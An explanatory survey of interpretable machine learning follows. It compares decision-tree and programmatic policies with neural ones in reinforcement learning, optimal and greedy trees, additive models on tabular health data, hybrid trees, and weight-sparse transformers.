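| Frozen lake, 4×4 | 16 | .67 | .96 | 2 seconds |
| Stock ordering | 101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 42 minutes |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 144 | .19 | .68 | over 2 hours |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −.10 | .52 | over 2 hours |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | .80 | .43 | over 2 hours |

On the 12×12 lake, the expert often passes through the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of the tree's eight leaves to copy the expert's actions there. But the small tree couldn't reproduce the expert's route, and the agent following it never reached the right side and fell into holes on the left. The direct search used its leaves only for squares that its own policy visited.

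The direct search reached its limit on noughts and crosses, where it had about $10^{20}$ possible trees to consider and its best tree after two hours was still much worse than VIPER's. The direct search also needs a written list of every transition, while VIPER needs only a simulator. Overall, the direct search did at least as well as VIPER in 11 of the 13 environments after two hours, and proved its tree optimal in seven. *SPOT* (2025) is a later framework for computing tree policies.

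### Greedy and optimised trees for prediction

Prediction is easier because all the examples are available from the start and the model's answers don't affect which cases come next, but finding the most accurate tree of a limited size is still NP-hard. For decades, most programs therefore used greedy methods such as CART, which pick the first question that looks best, split the data and repeat on each part without revising earlier questions.

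A greedy method can't simply choose the question that most improves accuracy. Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers repay and 20 default. One question separates 40 borrowers who all repay from a group with 40 who repay and 20 who default. The best prediction for both groups is still "repay", so the number of mistakes stays at 20, even though the question has made the defaulters easier to isolate. CART instead measures how mixed each group is, using the Gini impurity $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share who repay. The question reduces the average impurity from 0.32 to about 0.27, which counts as an improvement. But lower impurity doesn't guarantee better accuracy, and a series of steps that each reduce impurity can still lead to a poor tree.

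With 100 yes-or-no features, optimising a full tree of depth 3 means choosing among about 90 trillion ways to fill in its seven questions, while a greedy method compares only 690 questions. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes two facts that make the search manageable. After the first question, the best left branch doesn't depend on the right branch, so a program can optimise them separately. That alone reduces the work to about four million comparisons. Asking the same questions in a different order (income then debt, or debt then income) leads to the same groups of examples, so the program can store the result for each group and reuse it. It can also drop a first question once it has proved that no tree starting with that question can beat the best tree so far.

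Each additional level still multiplies the work by nearly 200 in this example, before any reuse or pruning, so a depth of 5 would take about 145 billion comparisons. The number of examples matters less. Early methods could prove optimality only for a few hundred examples or for very shallow trees, but van der Linden and colleagues say that current ones can handle hundreds of thousands of examples. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues note in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) that optimal methods still struggle with hundreds of features or deep trees.

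*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared training times on 79 classification datasets. GOSDT, a program that searches for the tree with the best balance of errors and leaves, took about 100 times as long to train as a standard greedy method. Its trees were much smaller than the greedy ones and only slightly less accurate.

Babbar and colleagues save most of that time by making greedy choices only near the leaves of a tree. They found that greedy choices there are close to optimal, while a bad choice near the top hurts performance. Their program, SPLIT, searches all combinations of questions for the first few levels and assumes greedy choices below them. It then replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. They report that SPLIT is over 100 times faster than fully optimal methods and loses almost no performance.

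### Was CART the problem?

Rudin objects that Breiman judged decision trees in general by the trees that CART could find. The computers of 1984 could not have searched for better ones, but programs can now find small, accurate trees "within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets". Rudin adds that Breiman had criticised other statisticians for the same mistake of assuming that their chosen model was the best of its kind.

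The logic is right, but the experiments of van der Linden and colleagues suggest that CART's main weakness is the size of its trees. They compared greedy and optimal trees on 109 real datasets. Earlier studies had found that optimal trees were one or two percentage points more accurate on average, and up to ten points on some datasets, but van der Linden and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on giving both methods the same depth limit. Without a limit, greedy trees can match or exceed the accuracy of optimal ones, but they need more leaves. However much data it has, the greedy method still misses the best tree at a fixed depth, and its trees stay larger when there is no depth limit.

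Rudin's point holds for someone who wants a tree small enough to read, because a greedy method may need a much larger tree to reach the same accuracy. It explains less of Breiman's comparison. CART normally grows a large tree and then prunes it, with no fixed depth limit. If Breiman grew his trees that way, better optimisation would probably have made the letter-recognition tree smaller, but it is unlikely to have closed the nine-point gap to the forest.

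## Interpretable policies in larger control tasks

The maze theorem doesn't cover the video game Ms. Pac-Man, even though the walls of its maze line up with the axes. Ghosts move through the corridors, the player collects many pellets instead of reaching one goal, and a program that plays from the screen gets pixels instead of coordinates. Robot tasks differ from the mazes of Mansour and colleagues in even more ways. Some of these differences only make the tree larger, but others make the proof fail.

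### Relaxing the assumptions

The proof still holds in higher dimensions, but its bound becomes too large to be useful. Choosing a corner in $d$ dimensions can take $2^d - 1$ comparisons, which is about 131,000 for a simulated robot with 17 state variables and about $10^{54}$ for a game with 180. These are upper limits, and it is an open problem whether much shallower trees exist. The extension to sparse starting points helps little, because a moving robot's joint angles and speeds are rarely zero.

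The theorem guarantees that a tree exists for any fixed map, even an unknown one, but a program without the map may not find the tree, as in the four-cell maze. If the layout changes between episodes, a single tree must also take the positions of the boxes as inputs. Such a tree still exists, because Dijkstra's algorithm only compares sums of distances, and an oblique tree can make the same comparisons. In two dimensions, however, the depth of this construction grows roughly like $k^2 \log k$ instead of $\log k$, because the tree now has to compute the path as well. The proof fails if obstacles move while the agent is walking, as the ghosts do, because it replaces one path with another of the same length, and the new path may reach a square at the same moment as a ghost.

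Obstacles of other shapes are less of a problem on a grid. Suppose two drugs are safe separately but dangerous when their doses add up to more than ten units. The forbidden region has a slanted edge, but if doses are whole numbers, about ten boxes cover it exactly. The bound grows with the number of boxes. A diagonal wall 1,000 squares long takes 1,000 boxes, so the construction allows 27 questions on a path but creates millions of regions. If the agent can move at any angle, the proof does not apply, because it requires paths made of horizontal and vertical steps.

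The proof also reorders steps, which works because going left and then up ends in the same place as going up and then left. A lunar lander or a walking robot has momentum, so the order of its actions matters and the proof fails even if nothing is random. The proof doesn't allow noise that moves the agent, either. In some Atari tests, for example, the game sometimes repeats the previous action, which can carry the agent past its turn at a corner.

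Extra goals add little depth. If the goal can be any of 100 known places and the agent is told which, seven more questions are enough to select the right one of 100 trees. If the agent has to collect $n$ pellets in any order, the tree must also check which ones are left. This adds at most $n$ questions to each path and multiplies the number of leaves by at most $2^n$. The theorem doesn't apply to some robot tasks because they have no goal to reach, and so no shortest path to follow. In HalfCheetah, for example, a simulated two-legged runner is rewarded for speed and penalized for effort.

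Finally, the theorem assumes the agent is given its coordinates. If a picture were black except for one white pixel marking the agent, a weighted sum of the pixels would give each coordinate, so an oblique tree would still work. In a real game, ghosts and pellets also change the pixels, so a weighted sum combines their effects with the agent's. It is unknown whether a small tree could play well from such pictures.

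Research on the Rashomon effect doesn't yet provide a substitute for the theorem either. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to copy one optimal policy. They verified that some networks behaved identically while relying on different features. But they compared only neural networks, so their results don't show whether a readable policy could behave the same way. The evidence for larger tasks comes from experiments.

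### Forty thousand copied policies

In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues fitted simpler policies to copy trained neural networks from a public collection. The simpler policies were linear formulas, ordinary trees, oblique trees and very small neural networks. The evaluation covered 16 environments: eight classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, four robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and four Atari games.

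They scored each policy by its reward, the time it took to compute an action and the size of its program. Before measuring time and size, they rewrote every policy as plain Python that does one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same interpretability score even when one had many more parameters than another.

| Tasks | Copied policies | Reward compared with the neural experts |
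|---|---|---|
| Classic control | about 35,000 | almost always matched |
| MuJoCo robots | about 5,000 | lower on average |
| Atari games | about 400 | lower on average |

Some fairly simple policies solved Pong, which has 20 state variables, and HalfCheetah, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. A policy solved a task if its score reached a threshold, and the researchers lowered some thresholds they found too strict. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they lowered the threshold from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the neural experts scored only 2,200.

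No type of policy was best on every task. A tree gave the best balance of reward and interpretability on Pong, and a small neural network did on LunarLander. Kohler and colleagues also found that a policy had to be fairly simple to solve Pong, and suggest that simplicity helped it to generalise. But the neural expert had already reached the threshold for solving Pong, so complexity in itself can't be the obstacle. Perhaps copying the expert worked less well for the more complex policies.

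They then trained a random forest to predict the interpretability of good policies from seven attributes of each environment, such as the length of an episode and the expert's score. The number of state variables was the most important attribute for both measures, with 81% of the total importance for computing time and 36% for program size. This is partly by construction, because a linear policy has one weight for every pair of state variable and action, so it needs 120 weights for Pong and 3,240 for Seaquest. Sixteen environments are also a small sample for ranking seven attributes, although the result is consistent with the $2^d$ in the maze theorem.

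The failure on Seaquest is weak evidence that no simple policy can solve it, because the 400 Atari policies were spread over four games and the largest trees had 128 nodes. A bad copy also doesn't rule out a good tree, as the 12×12 frozen lake showed.

Simpler policies were also faster to verify. A safety engineer might want to prove, for example, that a lander close to the ground never thrusts downwards. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random questions of this kind for each environment and timed a program that answers them for small neural networks. The time fell exponentially as the networks became more interpretable by their measures.

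### Atari from object positions

A program called OCAtari supplied all of these Atari policies with a list of the objects in the game and their positions. A Pong policy, for example, received the coordinates of the ball and the paddles. The policies therefore didn't have to find the objects in the screen image, which is probably the hardest step for a readable model.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) introduced INTERPRETER, a method that copies a neural network into an oblique tree and writes the tree out as a Python program. An oblique tree can test the difference between two features, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat the neural networks they copied on six of eight Atari games and got comparable scores on the other two. Ordinary trees scored far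 below the networks, even with many nodes.

Seaquest was one of those eight games. This result and the later failure don't necessarily conflict, because the 2024 experiment compared each tree with its own teacher, while the 2025 evaluation required a score of 2,000. INTERPRETER also ignored features that never change, which reduced Seaquest from 172 features to 54.

More recent systems have a language model write the policy as a program. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) gave a model the list of objects and let it revise its program after each game, for up to 20 games. One Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and kept arriving late. The next version used a rule that is still easy to understand: move towards where the ball will be five steps later. The score rose from −8 to +18.

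The programs beat PPO, a standard method for training neural policies, on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, even when PPO trained for 20 million steps. PPO did better on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The reported scores come from the best game in each run, so typical scores may be lower. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues also report Python programs that compete with deep reinforcement learning on Atari.

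A program can also keep working when the task changes, whereas a maze tree needs rebuilding if an obstacle moves. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with three programs for Flappy Bird, a game about steering a bird through gaps between pipes. Unmodified, all three kept the bird alive with stronger gravity and narrower gaps. In five other tests a program failed, and adjusting only its numbers restored full survival in three of them. This didn't help when gravity was reversed, which required a different program.

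Another approach makes only part of the policy readable. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026), logical rules use the list of objects to choose a skill at every step, and a separately learned function for that skill then chooses the action. A reader can see why the agent switched skills but not why it made a particular move.

### Starting from the screen

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) use a neural network to turn four successive game images into 16 numbers, and a simple model learns to predict the trained agent's action from those numbers. They tested this on Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, and also tested LunarLander, where the simple model gets eight physical quantities directly. The table shows how much of the original agent's score each simple model kept, for agents trained with PPO and with DQN, another standard method.

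| Original agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100% | 74% | 64% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100% | 87% | 42% |
| Road Runner, PPO | 103% | 107% | about 0% |
| Road Runner, DQN | 99% | 91% | about 0% |
| LunarLander, PPO | 82% | 99% | −258% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 46% | 198% | −1,471% |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action's number as a quantity. If actions 2 and 12 are both plausible, it may output action 7, which could be unrelated to either.

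The trees nearly match the original agents on both Atari games, but they are hard to read. The one for Ms. Pac-Man begins with "Is feature 13 at most 0.81?", and nobody has established what feature 13 means. The network that computes the features still does the perception and may do much of the decision-making too. The published diagrams show trees cut to a depth of three, while the scores are for the full trees. A reader can understand the LunarLander tree, where a question might be about vertical speed, but that tree loses more of the original agent's score.

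These percentages also depend on how good the original agent was. A third training method, A2C, produced agents that always took the same action in both Atari games, so a tree with a single leaf copied them perfectly. A model can also agree with the agent more often than another model does and still earn less reward. On LunarLander with DQN, the tree chose the agent's action in 78% of states and logistic regression in 73%, yet logistic regression earned more than four times as much reward.

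Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out the Ms. Pac-Man tree's actions by hand. The four test questions give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree starts with feature 13 and uses thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08. The participants may therefore have seen a different tree, which makes the study hard to use as evidence about the published one.

In some games, ordinary code can find the objects without a neural network. Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, had an AI coding agent write and repeatedly revise a program for Breakout until it reached the maximum score of 864. That version read the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory. The agent then replaced the memory reads with code that finds both objects on the screen by colour, and the program reached 864 again.

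Weng ran a similar process on 57 Atari games without human help. On a scale where 1 is human performance, the programs that played from screen images had a median score of 0.81 after almost 10 million steps of play. Two versions of PPO reached about 0.88 and 0.92 after 10 million steps. PPO was much stronger on several games, including Road Runner and Video Pinball. On Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of precise moves, one program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 short action sequences, so it had no general strategy that a reader could learn.

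Objects in Atari games have simple shapes and colours, which makes them unusually easy to detect. Weng doubts that code without a neural network could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large image dataset, well.

### Simulated robots

Perception is not a problem for simulated robots when the simulator reports their joint angles and speeds. In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht showed that linear policies can solve MuJoCo tasks. A linear policy for HalfCheetah has 102 weights, one for each pairing of a state variable with a motor. Kohler and colleagues' 64-node trees matched the neural networks they were trained to imitate on HalfCheetah and on Swimmer, a snake-like robot, but failed to control Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d.

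Larger trees narrow the gap with neural policies but don't eliminate it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trained trees with up to 1,024 leaves to copy neural policies. The trees scored close to the neural policies on most classic tasks and matched them on Swimmer, where both scored 355. The table compares the trees' results on two harder robots with those of other methods. The tests used different versions of the simulations, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

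| Policy | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Neural teacher of Ringer and Tokic | 8,898 | 3,917 |
| Their tree, up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 1,815 |
| Program of Ahmed and colleagues | 3,959 | 1,389 |
| Program of Weng, with planning | 11,837 | not reported |
| Threshold of Kohler and colleagues for "solved" | 3,000 | 2,000 |

A simple policy can therefore count as solving HalfCheetah with about a third of the neural teacher's score. The Walker2d scores are also easy to misread, because the robot earns a point for every step it stays upright. Ahmed and colleagues' program moved the robot only 3.12 metres in 1,000 steps, so most of its 1,389 points came from not falling over. Its HalfCheetah score does reflect running, at 4.25 metres per second.

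Weng's program scores highest, but it relies on simulation as well as rules. At each step, it tries short sequences of actions in a simulation of the robot and uses the best one to adjust its gait. On the four-legged robot Ant, a similar program scored 3,162 with gait rules alone and 6,146 after Weng's agent added planning and further refinements. A person can understand the method but can't work out the next action without running the simulation. The program also needs an accurate model of the robot, much as the maze construction needs a map.

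Ringer and Tokic also tried to shrink their trees. Their method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones and keeps the change if the reward doesn't fall too far. A tree for balancing a pole needed only six leaves. On a version of LunarLander with continuous engine power, the score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. Results varied so much between landings that the dip may be due to chance, but the largest tree was clearly not three times as good as either smaller tree.

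Other training methods find small policies directly. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (2026) reports a LunarLander tree with 32 leaves that performs about as well as a VIPER tree with more than 1,300. On BipedalWalker, a walking robot with 24 state variables, its trees beat neural networks by about 3%. For such tasks, the leaves can hold linear formulas instead of fixed actions, which makes each leaf harder to read. *BASIL* (2025) reports that short, evolved lists of rules match deep reinforcement learning on most of the control tasks tested. Most of these successes are on tasks with few state variables, which is consistent with the 2025 evaluation.

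### Go, chess and protein folding

Mansour and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that interpretable models matching the best programs might exist undiscovered for Go, chess, protein folding and Atari. In all four domains, researchers had successful black boxes but no interpretable equivalent.

Results on some Atari games have since supported that caution. A 64-node tree can match a neural network when the tree is given the object positions, and a program without a neural network can get a perfect score on Breakout from the screen image. No known interpretable model matches neural networks at Go, chess or protein folding.

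To prove that no simple interpretable model can match the best neural networks at Go, someone would first have to limit the model's size, to exclude the huge lookup tree that plays perfectly. They would then have to prove that every model within that limit plays worse than the best networks.

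## Simple models on tables, images and text

If simple models can match the most accurate ones because of noise in the data, they should do well on tables of facts about people and badly on photographs, where the picture nearly always determines the answer. The results on tables mostly fit this prediction. It is harder to test on images and text, because no known model of them is both accurate and small enough for a person to read in full.

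### Additive models and AUC

Many of the strongest readable models for tables are generalized additive models. Such a model has one curve for each feature. It reads off the height of each curve for the case at hand and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = a + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d).$$

A standard formula then turns the score into a probability. A linear model is the special case where every curve is a straight line, which is often too restrictive. In Rudin's example, the predicted risk of rearrest should fall with age and then level off, and a straight line can't do that. Rudin counts additive models as simple when they fit on a sheet of paper.

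A plain additive model can't represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. One example is a lamp that is on when exactly one of two switches is on. Whatever curves the model learns for the two switches, the scores of the two settings that light the lamp add up to the same total as the scores of the two that don't. The model therefore can't score both settings that light the lamp above both that don't.

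Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine (EBM) gets around this by adding terms for selected pairs of features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as completely interpretable. That is generous, since few people would add up dozens of curves and pair terms by hand, but a reader can see exactly what each term contributes.

Researchers often compare such models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC is useful when one outcome is rare. If 6% of people have had a heart attack, a model that always answers "no" is right 94% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5.

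### Ten models and 442,067 people

In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compared ten models on a US health survey. The models had to predict which of 442,067 respondents had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. One of the black boxes, TabICL, is a tabular foundation model, a large network already trained on other tables. It takes the new table's training rows as input and makes predictions without further training.

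| Model | AUC, 39 features | AUC, 37 features | AUC, 15 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 | 0.8218 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

For the main comparison, Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, leaving 37 features. The two removed features may be consequences of the heart attack and so reveal the answer. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05. The EBM and the best black box differed by 0.001, about a fiftieth of that drop. The researchers had decided in advance that a gap under 0.005 would not matter, and the EBM stayed within that margin against all nine other models.

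As the noise account predicts, very different methods all reach about the same AUC, well short of 1. This suggests that the survey answers contain little further information for a more complex model to use, although all ten models could be missing the same pattern. Even logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best model, so the curves added little here.

The result also held when Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the trained models, unchanged, to 430,755 people from the next year's survey. The AUCs changed by less than 0.002. But the outcome is a past heart attack that the person survived and reported, so the study doesn't show how well any of these models predicts future heart attacks.

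### Comparisons across many datasets

A single survey may be unusually easy for simple models. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, found a larger gap between simple models and black boxes on eight smaller datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, including diabetes, spam and wine quality. The average AUC was 0.883 for a linear model, 0.900 for an additive model without pair terms and 0.917 for the black boxes, so allowing curves closed half of the linear model's gap.

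The 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. Picking the best of the four for each dataset would do at least as well, so the full gap is probably larger than 0.017. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions. An EBM can include some interactions, so it might have closed part of the gap.

Their main experiment examined a common alternative, keeping the black box and explaining it with one curve per feature. They built new predictors by adding up such curves. The best used SHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution to a prediction, and reached an AUC of 0.895, slightly below that of the additive model they had fitted directly. They also proved that when the features are independent, no set of curves can convey the black box's interactions. A reader who sees only the curves therefore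 learns about as much as they would from an additive model. The black box still predicts better, but the curves don't show what makes it more accurate.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest direct comparison of additive models with standard methods in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They tested seven additive models against seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, carefully tuning each one, for a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on such data. This means that interpretable models aren't always less accurate, though they could still be slightly less accurate on average or much less accurate on a few datasets.

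*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers many more datasets, 216, but compares 16 interpretable methods only with one another, so it doesn't show how much accuracy any of them loses to a black box. It does show how much the choice among them matters. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, EBMs came first and plain linear models came near the bottom. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did about as well as EBMs. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, EBMs had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them. Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the yes-or-no answers didn't produce a clear order either.

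The same benchmark roughly measured noise in the numerical tasks by the error from predicting each example's value from that of its nearest neighbour. More noise by this measure hurt every method, but it didn't change which ones did best, apart from a nearest-neighbour model. This is weak evidence about the noise account, because random noise in a numerical outcome adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error, which makes the differences between models less important without changing their order. Testing the account would require measuring how the gap between simple models and a black box changes with noise.

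Symbolic regression did well on small datasets but fell behind other readable methods as the number of examples grew. Longer training didn't help. The researchers think its strong preference for short formulas kept it from fitting the finer patterns that larger datasets reveal. This matches the earlier split of a measured gap into accuracy lost to simplicity and shortfall. With more data, the other models' shortfall shrinks, and the accuracy lost by keeping formulas short starts to show.

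Black boxes for tables are also improving. *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for running tabular foundation models, reports that these models are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees (around 85–88% against 83–86%). If that holds on noisy problems, it counts against Rudin's statement that very complex networks have made no progress there. But those averages mix noisy and clean datasets. In the heart study, where the data are clearly noisy and include hundreds of thousands of examples, TabICL had almost no advantage over boosted trees or the EBM.

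### When a gap is large enough to matter

An AUC gap of 0.017 means that the black box correctly orders 17 more pairs out of every 1,000. How much this matters depends on how the ranking is used. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose a cut-off for each model that would catch about 85% of past heart attacks. In a group of 100,000 people like those in the survey, the EBM would flag about 35,000, of whom about 4,800 had actually had a heart attack. The figures for XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, are nearly identical. For this use, choosing between the two models makes almost no difference, while moving the cut-off could mean flagging thousands more or fewer people.

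Percentages of "predictive power" can mislead because 90% is a much better result on a noisy problem than on a clean one. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Suppose this means 90% of the improvement over always guessing the more common outcome, and that such guessing is wrong 30% of the time. If the best black box is wrong 20% of the time, the simple model is wrong 21% of the time, a difference few users would notice. If the black box is wrong only 1% of the time, the simple model is wrong 3.9% of the time, almost four times as often.

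In the best-known cases of equal accuracy (the FICO credit data, the three-rule model for rearrest and the New York manholes), the problems are noisy and the differences in accuracy are small. The rearrest model, though, was compared with COMPAS, a single commercial product, and a better black box might exist. Rudin says that many other noisy problems need a slightly more complex model than the manholes did, such as a sparse additive model or a small optimised tree.

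A simple model that really is one point less accurate can still be worth using if reading it exposes a larger problem. Rudin reports that the New York engineers' comments on the logistic regression made the whole system more accurate. In the heart study, with the same cut-off for both sexes, the EBM caught 89.0% of past heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women. The model's terms showed how sex affected the score through its interactions with age, general health and smoking. The researchers edited those terms and adjusted the starting score for each group, which reduced the average gap between men and women from about 13 points to one.

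That repair didn't require a readable model, though, because setting separate cut-offs for men and women worked about as well and also worked on XGBoost. The EBM's advantage was that people could see where the gap came from. It was also fast, scoring 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

### Leaving the hard cases to a black box

When a readable model loses accuracy, most of the loss may come from a minority of cases. A hybrid can pass those cases to a black box and answer the rest with a small tree. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* studies how to build such a hybrid, in which some leaves of the tree give a yes-or-no answer and others send the case to the black box. The questions on the path show why the tree passed a case on, but the tree doesn't explain the black box's answer.

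The simplest method grows an ordinary CART tree and then assigns each leaf either a fixed prediction or the black box. The user sets a penalty $\lambda$ for every case sent to the black box. Suppose a leaf contains 100 borrowers, of whom 70 repaid and 30 defaulted, and the black box misclassifies 20 of the 100. Predicting "repay" for everyone in the leaf makes 30 mistakes. With $\lambda = 0.05$, using the black box gives 20 mistakes plus a penalty of 5, for a total of 25, so the method uses the black box for this leaf. With $\lambda = 0.15$, the total rises to 35, so the method predicts "repay" instead.

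This rule separates noisy cases from complicated ones, because the black box is useful only where the tree has missed a pattern. If the 30 defaults were pure chance, the black box would also be wrong about nearly 30 borrowers, and even a small penalty would keep the leaf readable.

CART chooses its questions without using any information about the black box, so another method might find a tree that divides the work between tree and black box better. The paper gives a limit on this improvement. Let $e$ be the error of the best tree that handles every case without the black box, and let $c$ be the cost per case of using the black box, defined as its error rate plus the penalty. Suppose that CART finds a tree with error $e$ and that the black box is equally accurate everywhere.

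The simple method can always choose to keep every case or pass on every case, so its cost is at most the smaller of $e$ and $c$. Now consider the best possible hybrid. In any region, answering with the more common outcome is wrong at most half the time. If the error there would be $m$, the hybrid pays either $m$ or $c$, and both are at least $2cm$ as long as $m$ and $c$ are no more than one half. Averaged over all regions, its cost is at least $2ce$. The difference between the two methods is largest when $c = e$, where it is at most

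$$e - 2e^2 = e(1-2e).$$

With a further argument, this also limits the extra errors for any given share of cases passed on. If the best full tree is wrong 5% of the time, the simple method makes at most 4.5 more errors per 100 cases than the ideal hybrid. The limit is highest, at 12.5 more errors per 100 cases, when the best full tree is wrong 25% of the time.

This result compares two hybrids, so it doesn't limit how much less accurate either can be than the black box. An extra 12.5 errors per 100 would also be a serious loss. The theorem adds terms to the limit to account for an imperfect CART tree and an uneven black box, and a very uneven black box makes the limit useless.

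The measured differences were much smaller. The table shows average accuracy on 15 datasets for the simple method and for an exact search that takes the black box into account.

| Least share of cases the tree answers | Exact search | CART, then conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86.1% | 85.4% |
| 50% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| 75% | 84.1% | 83.9% |

Requiring the tree to handle three quarters of the cases instead of one quarter lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2 percentage points on average. The averages leave out three artificial problems similar to the lamp with two switches, where CART chooses poor questions and the exact search did better. They also leave out two larger datasets, including the FICO credit data, on which the exact search ran out of memory.

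### Images and human concepts

A decision tree that splits on single pixels is unlikely to classify photographs well, so researchers often put a neural network in front of the readable model. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first estimates concepts that people understand, such as the shape of a bird's bill, and a second stage uses only those concepts to choose the answer. Such models tend to be less accurate than networks without this restriction. The second stage is often a neural network as well, so people may not be able to follow even the step from concepts to answer.

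*Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* replaces that second stage with a hybrid tree, which identifies 200 bird species from 112 concepts and sends difficult images to an unrestricted network that works from pixels. The tree had a depth of 8, enough for at least one leaf per species. It classified 57% of the images itself, and the hybrid matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model whose second stage had about 60,000 parameters.

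For those images, a person can follow every step from the concepts to the species, but not how the first network decided that the bill was hooked. A wrong concept can therefore lead to a wrong answer through steps that look sensible. For the other 43%, the only readable explanation is the reason for passing them on. The comparison is with another restricted model, so it doesn't show that the hybrid matches the best black box.

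Text is harder to reduce to a list of concepts, as Barbiero and colleagues found with their concepts-only model of children's stories. Those stories are simpler than most text, so a longer list of concepts would probably still miss a lot.

### Language models with most of their connections removed

Researchers can also train a network so that its internal steps are easier to trace, without choosing the concepts in advance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). A transformer's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so each part depends on many others.

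Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of parts that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activity. Counted by connections, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the parts in the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model uses them.

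One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, which moves information from earlier in the text to later, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then writes the matching mark.

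Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. A high average indicates a list inside a list, which needs two. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested this, the full model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had seen is much stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of a circuit.

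### What sparsity costs

For a model of fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off. If the number of nonzero weights stays the same, both prediction and readability improve, because there are more possible connections to choose from during training and each neuron has fewer nonzero ones.

The main drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore have to accept a much weaker model. Better software could reduce the difference, but Gao and colleagues think that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and that it is infeasible to train a readable model this way that matches the most capable systems.

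They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A survey from a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists the amount of computing needed and this limit on size as open problems. So width improves the trade-off at the sizes researchers have tested, but nobody knows whether it still does in much larger models.

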